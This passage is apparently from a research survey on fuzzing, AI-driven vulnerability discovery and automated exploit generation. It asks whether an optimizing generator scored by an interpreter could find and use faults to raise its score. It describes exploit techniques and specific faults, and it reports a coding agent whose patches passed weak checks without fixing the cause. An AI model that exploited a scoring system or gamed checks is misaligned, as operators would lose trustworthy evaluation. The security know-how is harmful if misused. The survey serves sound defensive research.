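The new method ranked first, but less than 1% separates the top and bottom rows, and the parser already ran 494,652 instructions on the three host files with no new objects attached. None of these runs found a bug in the parser, which Microsoft had already fuzzed for months, fixing what it found. The only fault came from a longer run of nearly five days, in which the looser network with random byte changes made 300,000 files. One of them caused recursion so deep that the parser ran out of stack memory. Learn&Fuzz is therefore better evidence about the conflict between validity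 and coverage than about finding faults.

That conflict matters for gatekeepers, because an operator who trains a generator to write acceptable output is also training it away from the inputs that break parsers. Designers of later fuzzers explicitly aim to balance the two. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) defines the ideal fuzzer as one that samples realistic programs but gives extra weight to those that exercise rare behaviour. *CovRL* (2024) trains a language model toward a similar goal. The model changes JavaScript programs, an engine runs them, and reinforcement learning updates the model according to the coverage achieved. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), the reward favours rarely covered code and penalises invalid inputs. CovRL therefore optimizes a generator against a real interpreter,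 although its designers chose a reward that leads toward faults.

### Language models that fuzz language runtimes

Language models now do more of the work that used to need a person. In *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Kaya and colleagues (2026) fuzzed the JavaScript engines inside PDF readers. Their tool, PDFuzzer, uses a language model to extract the dependencies between functions from the manuals. For example, a program can remove a form field only if an earlier call added a field with the same name. The model writes these rules as formal constraints, and a constraint solver finds values that satisfy them, so the fuzzer can produce long, coherent sequences of calls. The model also infers descriptions for the functions missing from the manuals, which make up over 30% of the total.

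PDFuzzer found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities in two weeks of testing on Adobe Acrobat Reader, Foxit PDF Reader and PDF-XChange Editor, while no rival tool found more than 6. Vendors had confirmed or fixed 26 of the 31 by publication. The comparison included a simpler fuzzer that also used a language model, so Guo and colleagues can credit part of the gain to the constraints and grammars they built around the model.

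*State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (Wong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) changes the fuzzer's feedback instead of its inputs. Once a fuzzer has run most of the code it can reach, new inputs rarely add coverage, even if they put the engine into a new state. In one bug, V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, stores a shortcut for reading a property of one type of object and later applies it to an object of another type. A safe run and a dangerous run can execute the same lines of code, so coverage doesn't distinguish them. Coverage misses a skipped line in the toy language for the same reason.

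In StateLens, a language model reads the engine's source code, comments and old bug reports, picks out internal values that seem to matter, and inserts small probes that report them. The model does this once per version of the engine, at an average cost of $6.45. An ordinary fuzzer then keeps any input that produces a new combination of these values, even when coverage is unchanged.

Over three months, StateLens found 68 new bugs in six JavaScript engines, and developers or vendors confirmed that at least 35 had security implications. In a 72-hour comparison it found 39 bugs, against 23 for Fuzzilli, the best competing fuzzer. StateLens is built on Fuzzilli and generates programs the same way, so the added feedback is the main difference. The two reached nearly the same code coverage. When Wong and colleagues removed 90% of StateLens's probes at random, the number of bugs it found in two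 engines fell from 19 to 11, while coverage hardly changed.

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) lets language models direct the search. An agent studies an old bug, looks for other places in the code that might share its cause, and writes test programs to check each guess. In about a month, the tool, AFuzz, found 40 bugs in V8, three of which other people had already reported. Google paid $35,000 in bounties for four of the 40. AFuzz also found 19 bugs in the engines behind Firefox and Safari, again starting from old V8 bugs.

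One AFuzz discovery resembles the toy language's wrong bound. V8 compiles WebAssembly, a restricted format for running code safely in browsers. A jump table in a WebAssembly program may have up to 65,520 entries. Part of the compiler counts the jumps to a point in the program and stores the count in a field that holds at most 65,535. The agent wrote a program with two tables of 33,000 entries that all lead to the same point. Each table is within the limit, but the total is 66,000, which the field records as 464. Later stages of the compiler rely on this wrong number and can read or write outside the memory they should use. Only the version that developers use for testing checks for this error.

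Each of these searches must first have a *harness*, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test and determines which code the fuzzer can reach. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Google had used language models to write harnesses for 272 C and C++ projects. One of them exposed a memory error in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Google said the error had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have found it. In *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, FuzzingBrain, a team that builds such tools, says it generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used in Chrome's open-source base and reported 30 vulnerabilities to their developers. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in automated bug-finding, also ran fuzzers alongside language models.

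Fuzzing is strong evidence that optimizing generators find unintended interpreter behaviour. New fuzzing tools found dozens of faults in these programs even though developers had already tested them heavily. The reports are also reliable, because each comes with an input that anyone can rerun. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), by Alex Kilian and Dustin Ingram of Google, puts the false positive rate of the company's fuzzing service close to zero, whereas AI agents that only read code often report faults that don't exist. But most of the programs tested are large, some with millions of lines of code. Small or formally verified interpreters are a separate question, which other researchers have studied with compiler fuzzers such as Csmith.

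### The price of each further fault

Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, the number of machines has to grow by a constant factor for each additional bug.

Their model explains why. It gives each kind of behaviour *i* that a program can show, including each fault, a probability *p_i* that a single random input triggers it. After *n* inputs, the expected number of kinds found is the sum over all *i* of 1−(1−*p_i*)^*n*. If a program has five faults, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, and so on down to 1 in 10 million, the expected number found is 1.7 after 10,000 inputs, 2.7 after 100,000 and 3.7 after a million. Each further fault takes ten times as many inputs to find because it is ten times rarer.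 Finding the most common fault again takes only about 1,000 inputs.

The measurements match this pattern well. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, the number found rose almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of machines. Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by running the fuzzers once and rescaling the clock. This assumes that machines lose no time coordinating, so they probably underestimate how many machines are needed. The pattern broke during a 90-day run on libxml2, a library that reads XML files, when discovery of new code suddenly sped up and then continued at a different rate.

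For a generator under selection, this law suggests that ten times as many tries may uncover only one more fault. But the law assumes that the search method stays the same. StateLens found 70% more bugs than Fuzzilli in the same time just by changing what it counted as new, and training can change a generator's method even more. A generator also needs only one fault that raises its score, and the law is little help in predicting when it will find the first.

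The same model can estimate how much remains undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next input will show something new. It is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. Suppose 10,000 inputs have taken nine different paths through a parser, in these numbers:

| Path | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
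|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 7,200 | 2,100 | 640 | 45 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three paths appeared once in 10,000 inputs, so the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 3 in 10,000, and the tester should expect to wait about 3,300 inputs for one. After *n* inputs, the chance that the next one shows a new behaviour is the sum of *p_i*(1−*p_i*)^*n*, where *p_i* is the chance that an input shows behaviour *i* and (1−*p_i*)^*n* is the chance that none of the first *n* inputs did. The expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is the sum of *n* *p_i*(1−*p_i*)^(*n*−1). Dividing that by *n* gives almost the same expression, because the exponents differ by only one and this hardly matters when *n* is large.

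The estimate could give the operator of a gatekeeper a number for the risk that remains after testing. However, it assumes that all inputs come from one unchanging source, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its inputs based on what it has already found. It measures only the chance of a new path, so it would miss a fault on path A. Like the clean tries in the previous section, it also applies only to the source that produced the sample, so a tester would learn very little about a trained generator from a month of uneventful fuzzing.

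OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that has continuously fuzzed open-source projects for a decade, had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to its project page. In July 2026 Kilian and Ingram gave a rounded total of "tens of thousands of bugs". Böhme and Falk cited an earlier figure of about 11,000 bugs in over 160 projects, or nearly 70 per project, compared with 50 per project in 2025. The total has therefore grown because projects were added, although the newer ones have had less time in the service.

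### After the crash

Fuzzing provides almost no evidence on whether optimizing generators use unintended interpreter behaviour, because the search stops at the point where use would begin. By default, LibFuzzer, one of the two fuzzers Böhme and Falk measured, ends its campaign at the first crash. A sanitizer typically halts the program at the first illegal memory access, where the ordinary version would often continue. In Dullien's terms, the test ends as soon as the program enters a weird state, before anyone can program the weird machine.

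In these papers, people judged how serious the bugs were after the search had finished. Wong and colleagues report that some of their bugs allowed an attacker to run code remotely, and that organisers of security competitions used some as puzzles. Guo and colleagues describe effects that range from leaking information to running arbitrary code. In both cases the fuzzer produced only an input that made the program fail, and a person or another system would still have had to turn that input into an exploit.

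Fuzzers also look mainly for crashes, so they are poor at finding faults that leave the interpreter running, like the valve-opening loop. A scored generator gains from such faults. Park and Yun cite V8's developers, who report that the engine's vulnerabilities rarely begin as memory corruption. Most are logic errors that become memory errors only when someone exploits them, and until then there may be no crash for a fuzzer to detect. The number of bugs that fuzzers find therefore probably underestimates the number of faults that a scored generator could use.

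Fuzzing offers at best indirect evidence of unprompted use, because people build fuzzers to find faults and choose the harness, sanitizer and feedback with that aim. Still, AFL keeps inputs that trigger new behaviour, regardless of whether they cause faults, and it finds faults along the way. An operator who rewarded a generator for variety, with no thought of security, might get a similar result. An ordinary task score usually favours whatever has worked before instead.

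Before its designers added random changes, the network in Learn&Fuzz had learned only to imitate valid PDF objects, which makes it the closest case here to a generator that was not directed to find faults. The 10,000 objects it generated exposed no bugs in the Edge parser. This is weak evidence that imitation is safe, because the versions designed to break the parser also found no bugs in runs of the same size.

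## AI systems told to find vulnerabilities: the AI Cyber Challenge and after

Unlike a fuzzer, which runs code without reading it, a language model can read the source, the comments and the specification of a file format, and can guess where a fault lies before running anything. The largest test so far of what this adds was the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 under DARPA, the US defence research agency, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find and repair faults in real programs without human help.

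In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the seven systems' source code, the organisers' database and discussions with the teams. They had unusually good access, but also a stake in the outcome. One author, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team, and others work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest.

### The final

Over about 143 hours, the seven systems received 53 challenge projects, each a copy of an open-source program in C or Java. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for calls to language models. Five projects had no harness and did not count towards the score. The other 48 came from 24 programs, ranging from 16,000 lines of code (libexif, which reads the data embedded in photographs) to 4.9 million (the network analyser Wireshark). Most of these programs interpret PDF files, images, XML or network traffic.

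The organisers had planted 63 faults in these projects. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old vulnerabilities, so that they could not have been in any language model's training data. Systems had to search the whole program in 16 projects, while in the other 32 they received a set of recent changes and had to look for faults those changes introduced.

To claim a fault, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise fail when run through a harness. The organisers could rerun the input, so a plausible description of a bug earned no points. A triggering input was worth up to two points and a working patch up to six, and both lost value with time. The organisers multiplied a team's score on each project by 1−(1−*r*)^4, where *r* is the share of its submissions on that project that were accurate, so a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6%. Redundant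 patches counted as errors, but extra triggering inputs for the same fault did not. One system, Lacrosse, generated over 1,200 triggering inputs for a single fault before it ran out of resources and crashed.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real faults found, by DARPA's count | 1 | 18 |
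| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Two success rates have been published for the final, both based on the 54 planted faults that teams found. The programme manager, Carney, gave the rate as 77% of 70 faults in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA then reviewed the total, decided that the final had contained 63 planted faults, and corrected its announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), to 86%. The other seven may have been in the five unscored projects, but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues confirm this. The total of 70 still appears in a podcast released six weeks later, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). The corrected announcement also gives 68% as the share of *identified* faults that teams patched, but the 43 patched faults are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found.

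The number of real faults is also uncertain. DARPA reports 18, whereas Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten programs and don't explain the difference. At least ten of the 15 real faults they list in Java programs make the program run out of memory or stack space, so an attacker could probably do little more than stop the program.

Carney defines DARPA's figure of about $152 as the cost per successful task, where a task can be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,400 successes, so many of them must concern the same faults. Dividing the total by the 54 planted faults gives roughly $6,600 per fault, including patches.

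The rise from 37% to 86% reflects differences between the two rounds as well as better models. According to DARPA (2024), nearly 40 systems were tested in the semifinal on five programs, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. Only the seven best teams competed in the final, and they ran their systems on their own cloud machines instead of in a tightly constrained sandbox. The final also used different programs, except for Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents.

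### Fuzzers and models feeding each other

Five of the seven systems ran two searches side by side. One used a fuzzer, usually with a model supplying some of its starting inputs. In the other, a model picked out suspicious places in the code, dropped the unlikely ones and tried to write an input that would trigger a fault at each of the rest. The remaining two systems, from the teams 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, triggered faults only by fuzzing and used models to assist the fuzzer.

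The model and the fuzzer passed partial results to each other. Suppose a model flags code in a PDF reader that may copy too much data into a buffer, and writes a file that reaches this code but doesn't overflow the buffer. The system passes the file to the fuzzer, which may trigger the overflow with a few random changes. A fuzzer can also get stuck at a condition it cannot satisfy, or reach a suspicious line without causing a crash. The system then sends the coverage record or the input to the model, which tries to identify what is missing. Some teams split this work between two agents, one to reach the suspicious code and the other to make it fail.

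Models mostly wrote Python scripts that produced the inputs when run, instead of writing the inputs directly. Zhang and colleagues found this striking because the goal was only the input. Scripts help with compressed data, for example, which hid one of the planted faults in the PDF library PDFBox. Writing a compressed stream byte by byte is very hard for a model, but writing a script that builds the text and calls a standard compression function is easy. A script can also fill in length fields and apply encodings correctly.

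### Which part found the faults

To judge how hard each planted fault was to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer, with no language model, on the same projects. They ran it three times, for up to six hours each, on 16 processor cores per harness.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the fuzzer alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by the fuzzer, found by at least one system | 8 | 14 | 22 |
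| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone therefore found over half of the faults. The organisers made some of these easy on purpose so that certain projects would test patching. Language models matter most for the 22 faults that the fuzzer missed. Several of these required an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or one that would pass a pattern match or survive a change of encoding. Coverage feedback gives a fuzzer little help in meeting such conditions, but a model can read them in the code and write an input that meets them.

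Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to language models. Their best evidence is the team FuzzingBrain, which added only models to plain fuzzing and triggered several faults that the fuzzer missed. But they inferred the models' role from how the systems differ. Nobody ran the seven systems without their models, and the contest logs were too incomplete to trace individual finds. The comparison also favours the fuzzer, which ran only on harnesses known to lead to a fault, while the competing systems had to divide their effort among as many as 55 harnesses.

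Reliability had a large effect on the scores. The systems that came second and third, from Trail of Bits and Theori, stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only applied the basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Systems also discarded valid finds. For example, a fault in systemd, which manages Linux services, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once rejected it. The two C faults that no team solved involved cryptographic calculations, which the models repeatedly got wrong.

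Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent, Claude Code, the triggering input for each of 63 faults and asked for a patch. For 53 of them, it wrote one that passed every automatic check, meaning that the program compiled, the input no longer crashed it, and the existing tests passed. Human reviewers rejected the patches for 20 of those 53 faults (38%). In a typical failure, the agent put a fixed limit on an endless loop and left its cause in place. Nobody had asked the agent to get round the checks, and it probably wasn't trying to. The checks failed as gatekeepers because they were weak tests, with no weird machine involved.

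### Frontier models on heavily tested software

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws, and began using it on open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate faults found by this and other Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of them without outside review, and had patched 629.

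The published entries include many parsers and language runtimes: the XML parser libexpat, the office suite LibreOffice, Wireshark, and jq, a small language for processing data. LibreOffice's font reader checked a position in an array against twice the array's real size, the same mistake as in the toy language but with a different wrong number. Other entries concern code that is meant to reject certain inputs, and its faults let forbidden inputs through without a crash. Twig, a template language for websites, has a sandbox mode that limits what an untrusted template may do, but one form of assignment bypassed those limits. Anyone could pass a signature check in the cryptographic library wolfSSL by submitting a signature made of two zeros.

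According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% can include duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The reviewed findings are also not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes those it considers serious. In May, Anthropic reported that 90.6% of 1,752 findings rated high or critical were real, but that only 62.4% deserved the rating.

Outsiders have been more critical. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades of severity and the maintainers put 51.3% there, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November he found that 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's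 public ledger were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the ledger.

The most detailed account from a maintainer of scanned software concerns curl, a data-transfer program and library with some twenty billion installations. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, and other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes when Mythos scanned its 178,000 lines. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged one to be a low-severity vulnerability, three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty lesser bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, though he thinks all of them are far better than traditional code analysers. He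 also hadn't seen any AI tool report a new kind of fault.

A bigger batch of 45 reported vulnerabilities arrived in November, when curl joined a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* classifies five as real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 as ordinary bugs, and three as not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, close to Anthropic's own rate, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The curl team had recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure somewhat.

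Testing has not found every vulnerability. By November the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, from all sources, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81. The rest are mostly logic errors, which fuzzers rarely find. He says AI tools can find code that contradicts its own comments or the protocol it implements. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system from the security firm Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 projects. Only 8% of these vulnerabilities were of the kinds that fuzzers are good at detecting. The company has named none of the projects, so outsiders cannot check the count, and many of the faults are missing permission checks in web applications rather than errors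 in interpreters.

According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Claude Opus 4.6 found a vulnerability in Firefox's JavaScript engine in twenty minutes, even though fuzzers test that engine constantly.

How many reports are false depends heavily on who sends them. The curl project ended its cash rewards in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. By April, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, it was instead receiving a stream of good reports, almost all produced by people with AI help, and maintainers of other projects had noticed the same change. But TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped taking submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October because so many were invalid. GitHub now requires a working demonstration with every report,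 according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The AI Cyber Challenge had a similar rule from the start.

### What the finders had to work with

These results are strong evidence that faults remain in mature interpreters and that AI can find them, but they are not evidence of unprompted use, because all these systems were told to look for faults. In the contest, a find was complete once the program failed, so a system had no reason to do anything further with the fault. The systems also had the full source code, harnesses that led into the right part of the program, and sanitizers that exposed silent errors. In 15 of the 22 cases where they beat the fuzzer, they also had a list of changes, at most 1,407 lines long, that contained the fault. A generator scored on its control plans would have none of this help unless its operator happened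 to provide it.

Some of the reports suggest that a capable model looking for faults would not need much luck to find some, even in very large and well-tested programs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the kernel's security list was full of duplicates because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Anyone who finds a bug with AI, he wrote, should assume that "somebody else found it too". Such duplicates would be rare if each search had only a tiny chance of finding a given fault. An operator can run the same models over an interpreter before a generator uses it, though curl's experience over the year suggests that one pass would not be enough.

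The contest did not test whether withholding source code offers protection, because every system could read the code. Withholding it may not protect open-source interpreters much, since models may have already trained on their code. When agents recently rewrote curl in Rust within a few weeks, Stenberg was not very impressed because, he said, every AI model had been training on curl's code for years.

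## From a bug to a working exploit: automated exploit generation

A fuzzer's task ends when it finds an input that makes a program fail. An exploit writer starts from that input and has to program the weird machine that the failure exposes. The machine's instructions are side effects of other people's code, so the exploit writer has to discover them, learn what else each one changes, and find an order that produces the desired result.

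Some bugs cannot be exploited. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a C program that copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. A tool that reads the source code would correctly report a bug, but modern compilers would typically round the buffer up to 16 bytes, so the copy does no damage. Whether an attacker can use a bug depends on details that exist only in the compiled program, such as where each variable sits in memory.

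Once a fault gives an attacker some control, the hard part is combining small effects. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a short function that adds an item to a list if nothing follows the current item. In the source code it accepts only list items, but once compiled it accepts any address with at least eight bytes of allocated memory behind it. An attacker who already controls an address can therefore use the function as one instruction of a weird machine, which checks whether a place in memory is empty and fills it if so. Such fragments are hard to combine because running one may change other parts of the program's memory, which changes what the next one does, and because a fragment may behave differently outside its usual place in the program. When Trail of Bits wrote the post in 2018, no tools existed for finding and classifying these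 fragments automatically.

In *PhD Thesis*, a blog post about his doctoral work, Sean Heelan says that exploit developers usually discard most of a fuzzer's crashing input once they understand the bug. They then often write a fairly complex program with several phases, each of which solves a different problem. For his doctorate, he split the job into phases that a search could solve one at a time, so that the total number of tries is the sum of the tries for each phase rather than their product, as with the valve-opening loop.

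### Solving for an exploit

The early systems relied on *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on an unknown input instead of an actual one. Whenever the program branches on the input, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. If the conditions on a path are that the input is above 10 and even, a program called a constraint solver can find an input that meets them, such as 12.

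Avgerinos and colleagues wrote the search for an exploit as a single formula. They look for an input *x* such that

Π_bug(*x*) ∧ Π_exploit(*x*)

is true. The condition Π_bug holds if *x* leads the program to do something unsafe, such as writing outside a variable. Π_exploit holds if *x* also makes the program run the attacker's code. The 12-byte copy satisfies the first condition, but no input satisfies both. Software verification normally tries to show that no input is unsafe, and AEG uses the same techniques to show that some input is exploitable.

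One program that AEG exploited is a Linux utility of about 3,400 lines for configuring wireless networks. AEG first explored the source code symbolically until it reached a path that wrote past the end of a variable, and solved for an input that followed this path. It then ran the compiled program on that input and recorded where the relevant data was in memory. It combined the conditions for following the path with those for taking control of the program, solved for a new input that met them all, and ran the program on that input to confirm that the exploit worked. This took less than a second.

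Loops can give a program infinitely many paths, so the search also has to choose among them. AEG ignores inputs too short to overflow anything. It also prioritizes paths where the programmer has already made a mistake, even a harmless one, because another mistake is more likely to follow. KLEE, a leading symbolic execution tool without these shortcuts, found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited. Across 14 open-source projects, AEG produced 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unreported flaws. But it needed the source code, and Avgerinos and colleagues did not address common defences, such as placing a program's parts at random addresses.

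In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, machines had to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help, whereas in the later AI Cyber Challenge a triggering input was enough to claim a fault. The Grand Challenge entrants combined symbolic execution with fast fuzzing. Heelan reviewed these systems when he began his doctorate and found the same two-step design as in earlier ones, including his own from 2009. They looked for an input that overwrote an address the program would later jump to, then used a solver to change some of that input's bytes. He considers this a conceptual flaw because it assumes that a crash can become an exploit in one step. He also found nobody working on automated exploits for language interpreters, browsers or operating system kernels, so these systems provide little evidence about interpreters of the kind a gatekeeper would protect.

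### Searching for a memory layout

Heelan targeted interpreters. An interpreter such as PHP's, which runs a large share of the code behind websites, keeps much of its data on the *heap*, a region of memory that a program borrows in blocks and returns later. The allocator decides where each block goes. If a flaw lets an input write past the end of a block, the write corrupts whatever the allocator put next to it, so an exploit needs data there that is useful to an attacker. A PHP program can't directly place two blocks side by side and can only influence the allocator by creating and destroying objects.

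*Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation* (Heelan, Melham and Kroening, 2018) automates this step with a random search that uses no model of how the allocator works. The system, SHRIKE, first collects short fragments of PHP code by changing the interpreter's own test programs. It keeps fragments that cause a new pattern of allocations, whereas an ordinary fuzzer would keep those that reach new code. SHRIKE then combines up to 1,000 fragments at random, runs the resulting program, and checks whether the two chosen blocks are the required distance apart.

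Before trying the search on PHP, they tested it on 2,592 artificial problems with three widely used allocators, allowing 500,000 tries per problem. The main difficulty was noise, their term for unwanted allocations that come along with the useful ones.

| Unwanted allocations before and after the first block | avrlibc | dlmalloc | tcmalloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% solved | 99% | 72% |
| 1 | 51% | 46% | 52% |
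| 4 | 41% | 33% | 37% |

The third allocator is harder without noise because it keeps small blocks of different sizes in separate areas. Across all nine of Heelan and colleagues' runs of the experiment, the search solved 78% of the problems at least once.

SHRIKE's PHP test paired three known vulnerabilities with ten kinds of object worth damaging, giving 30 problems with a 12-hour limit for each. SHRIKE solved all 15 problems without noise and 6 of the 15 with noise. A successful search took an average of 571 seconds and 720,000 candidate programs. Eight of the nine failures involved the same vulnerability, whose block had a size so common in PHP that other allocations kept interfering.

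Blind search does this well because a layout problem has a great many solutions. The two blocks can be anywhere in memory as long as they are the right distance apart, and the order in which a program fills the gaps usually doesn't matter. An estimate of how likely a generator is to find an exploit can therefore be far too low if it counts only one route to the fault, as the calculation for the toy language's valve does, and thousands of other programs reach the same fault.

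SHRIKE's results also assume that the allocator behaves predictably, that the attacker knows the heap's starting state, and that nothing else uses the heap in the meantime. The search produces only one part of an exploit. When Heelan and colleagues built a complete exploit for a fourth PHP vulnerability, they wrote most of it by hand and marked where SHRIKE should arrange the memory, which it did in under ten seconds. All of SHRIKE's candidates were ordinary PHP programs, so a gatekeeper that checked only whether a program was well formed would have accepted them.

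Heelan's next system, Gollum (2019), searched for more of the exploit and was tested on ten vulnerabilities in the PHP and Python interpreters. Finding a layout could take much longer than everything else, so Gollum first ran the interpreter with a special allocator that produced any layout on request. It searched for a way to reach the layout only if an exploit was possible from there. Heelan also replaced the random search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the candidates that bring the two blocks closest together. Because it gave this partial credit, the algorithm solved the layout problems far better than random search.

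### Compiling a program onto another program's code

Newer defences restrict what a weird machine can do. *Control-flow integrity* limits a running program to the jumps that an analysis of its code has identified as legitimate. An attacker who has corrupted the memory can no longer send the program to an arbitrary instruction and has to use those jumps.

Ispoglou, AlBassam and colleagues (2018), in *Block Oriented Programming*, asked how much an attacker could still compute under such a defence. Their tool, BOPC, works like a compiler that targets a vulnerable program instead of a processor. The attacker writes a small program, called the payload, in a dialect of C. For each statement, BOPC searches the target for a *basic block*, a run of instructions with no jump except at its end, that has the same effect. It then looks for permitted paths from each chosen block to the next that don't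 undo the work so far. BOPC outputs a list of values to write into memory before the payload starts. With those values in place, the target program carries out the payload while following only permitted paths.

Ispoglou and colleagues prove that choosing the blocks is NP-hard, so every known method that solves all cases can become impractically slow as the problem grows. The choice is hard because the path to one block may spoil the conditions for reaching another. BOPC therefore tries the shortest connections first, on the theory that a short path usually imposes fewer conditions. This rule can fail, since a single step may depend on an equation that is very hard to satisfy, but it worked well in their tests.

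BOPC succeeded in 105 of 130 cases (81%) when tested with 13 payloads on each of ten programs with known vulnerabilities, including the web servers nginx and Apache. The success rate differed greatly between simple payloads and useful ones.

| Payload | Programs on which it worked, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Each of six payloads that set, change or read a few values | 10 |
| Loop without end | 10 |
| Write to a chosen place in memory | 8 |
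| Loop up to some limit | 8 |
| Choose between two actions | 6 |
| Loop until a condition holds | 5 |
| Print a message | 5 |
| Start a command shell | 3 |

The six simplest payloads account for 60 of the successes. The other seven worked in 45 of 70 cases, or 64%. One of the printed messages was a single character long. *Steroids for DOPed Applications* (2020), a later paper on the same kind of attack, calls the programs that BOPC produces "rather simple". In five of the seven failures to start a shell, the search had no block to use because the target program never calls the operating system function that starts another program.

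The tests also began with most of the attacker's work already done. Ispoglou and colleagues assumed a flaw that lets the attacker write any value to any writable address, as often as necessary. They chose the starting points themselves and used a debugger to simulate the memory writes. The 81% therefore measures how often a weird machine can run a given program once an attacker can write to its memory at will. Within those limits, the NP-hardness result offered little protection. BOPC found the shell payload in nginx in 55 seconds, after about 13 minutes of preparation that later runs can reuse.

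For a generator working for a score, the top half of the table matters more than the bottom row. An attacker who wants a shell has to make the target do something elaborate, but a generator whose score depends on one number in memory gains just by changing that number. Ispoglou and colleagues note that altering a single piece of data, such as the variable that marks a user as an administrator, can be enough for a real attack too. If the score is stored where the fault can reach it, the step from finding the fault to using it may be much shorter than the history of shell-producing exploits suggests.

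### Reinforcement learning against a processor cache

Reinforcement learning has also produced exploits for a hardware flaw. A processor's cache is a small memory, shared between programs, that holds recently used data and can be read faster than main memory. In a cache-timing attack, one program times its own reads to work out which data another program has used, even though the system is supposed to keep the two apart.

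*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) turned the attack into a guessing game. In each round, a victim program holds a secret address. The learning agent can read one of its own addresses and see whether the data was in the cache, let the victim use its secret address, or guess the secret and end the round. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and every other action loses 0.01. The agent starts with no description of the cache and no examples of attacks. A follow-up paper, *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025), points out that the method needs only a way to act and observe, whatever the structure of the cache.

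The agent found working attacks on all 17 simulated set-ups in the main test, which differed in cache size, cache design and what the attacker could do. It also learned directly on three Intel processors, where its guesses were between 99.3% and 100% accurate. Each of these searches took several hours. Working out by hand which data a processor's cache discards first can take up to 100 hours, and a person would then still have to design the attack.

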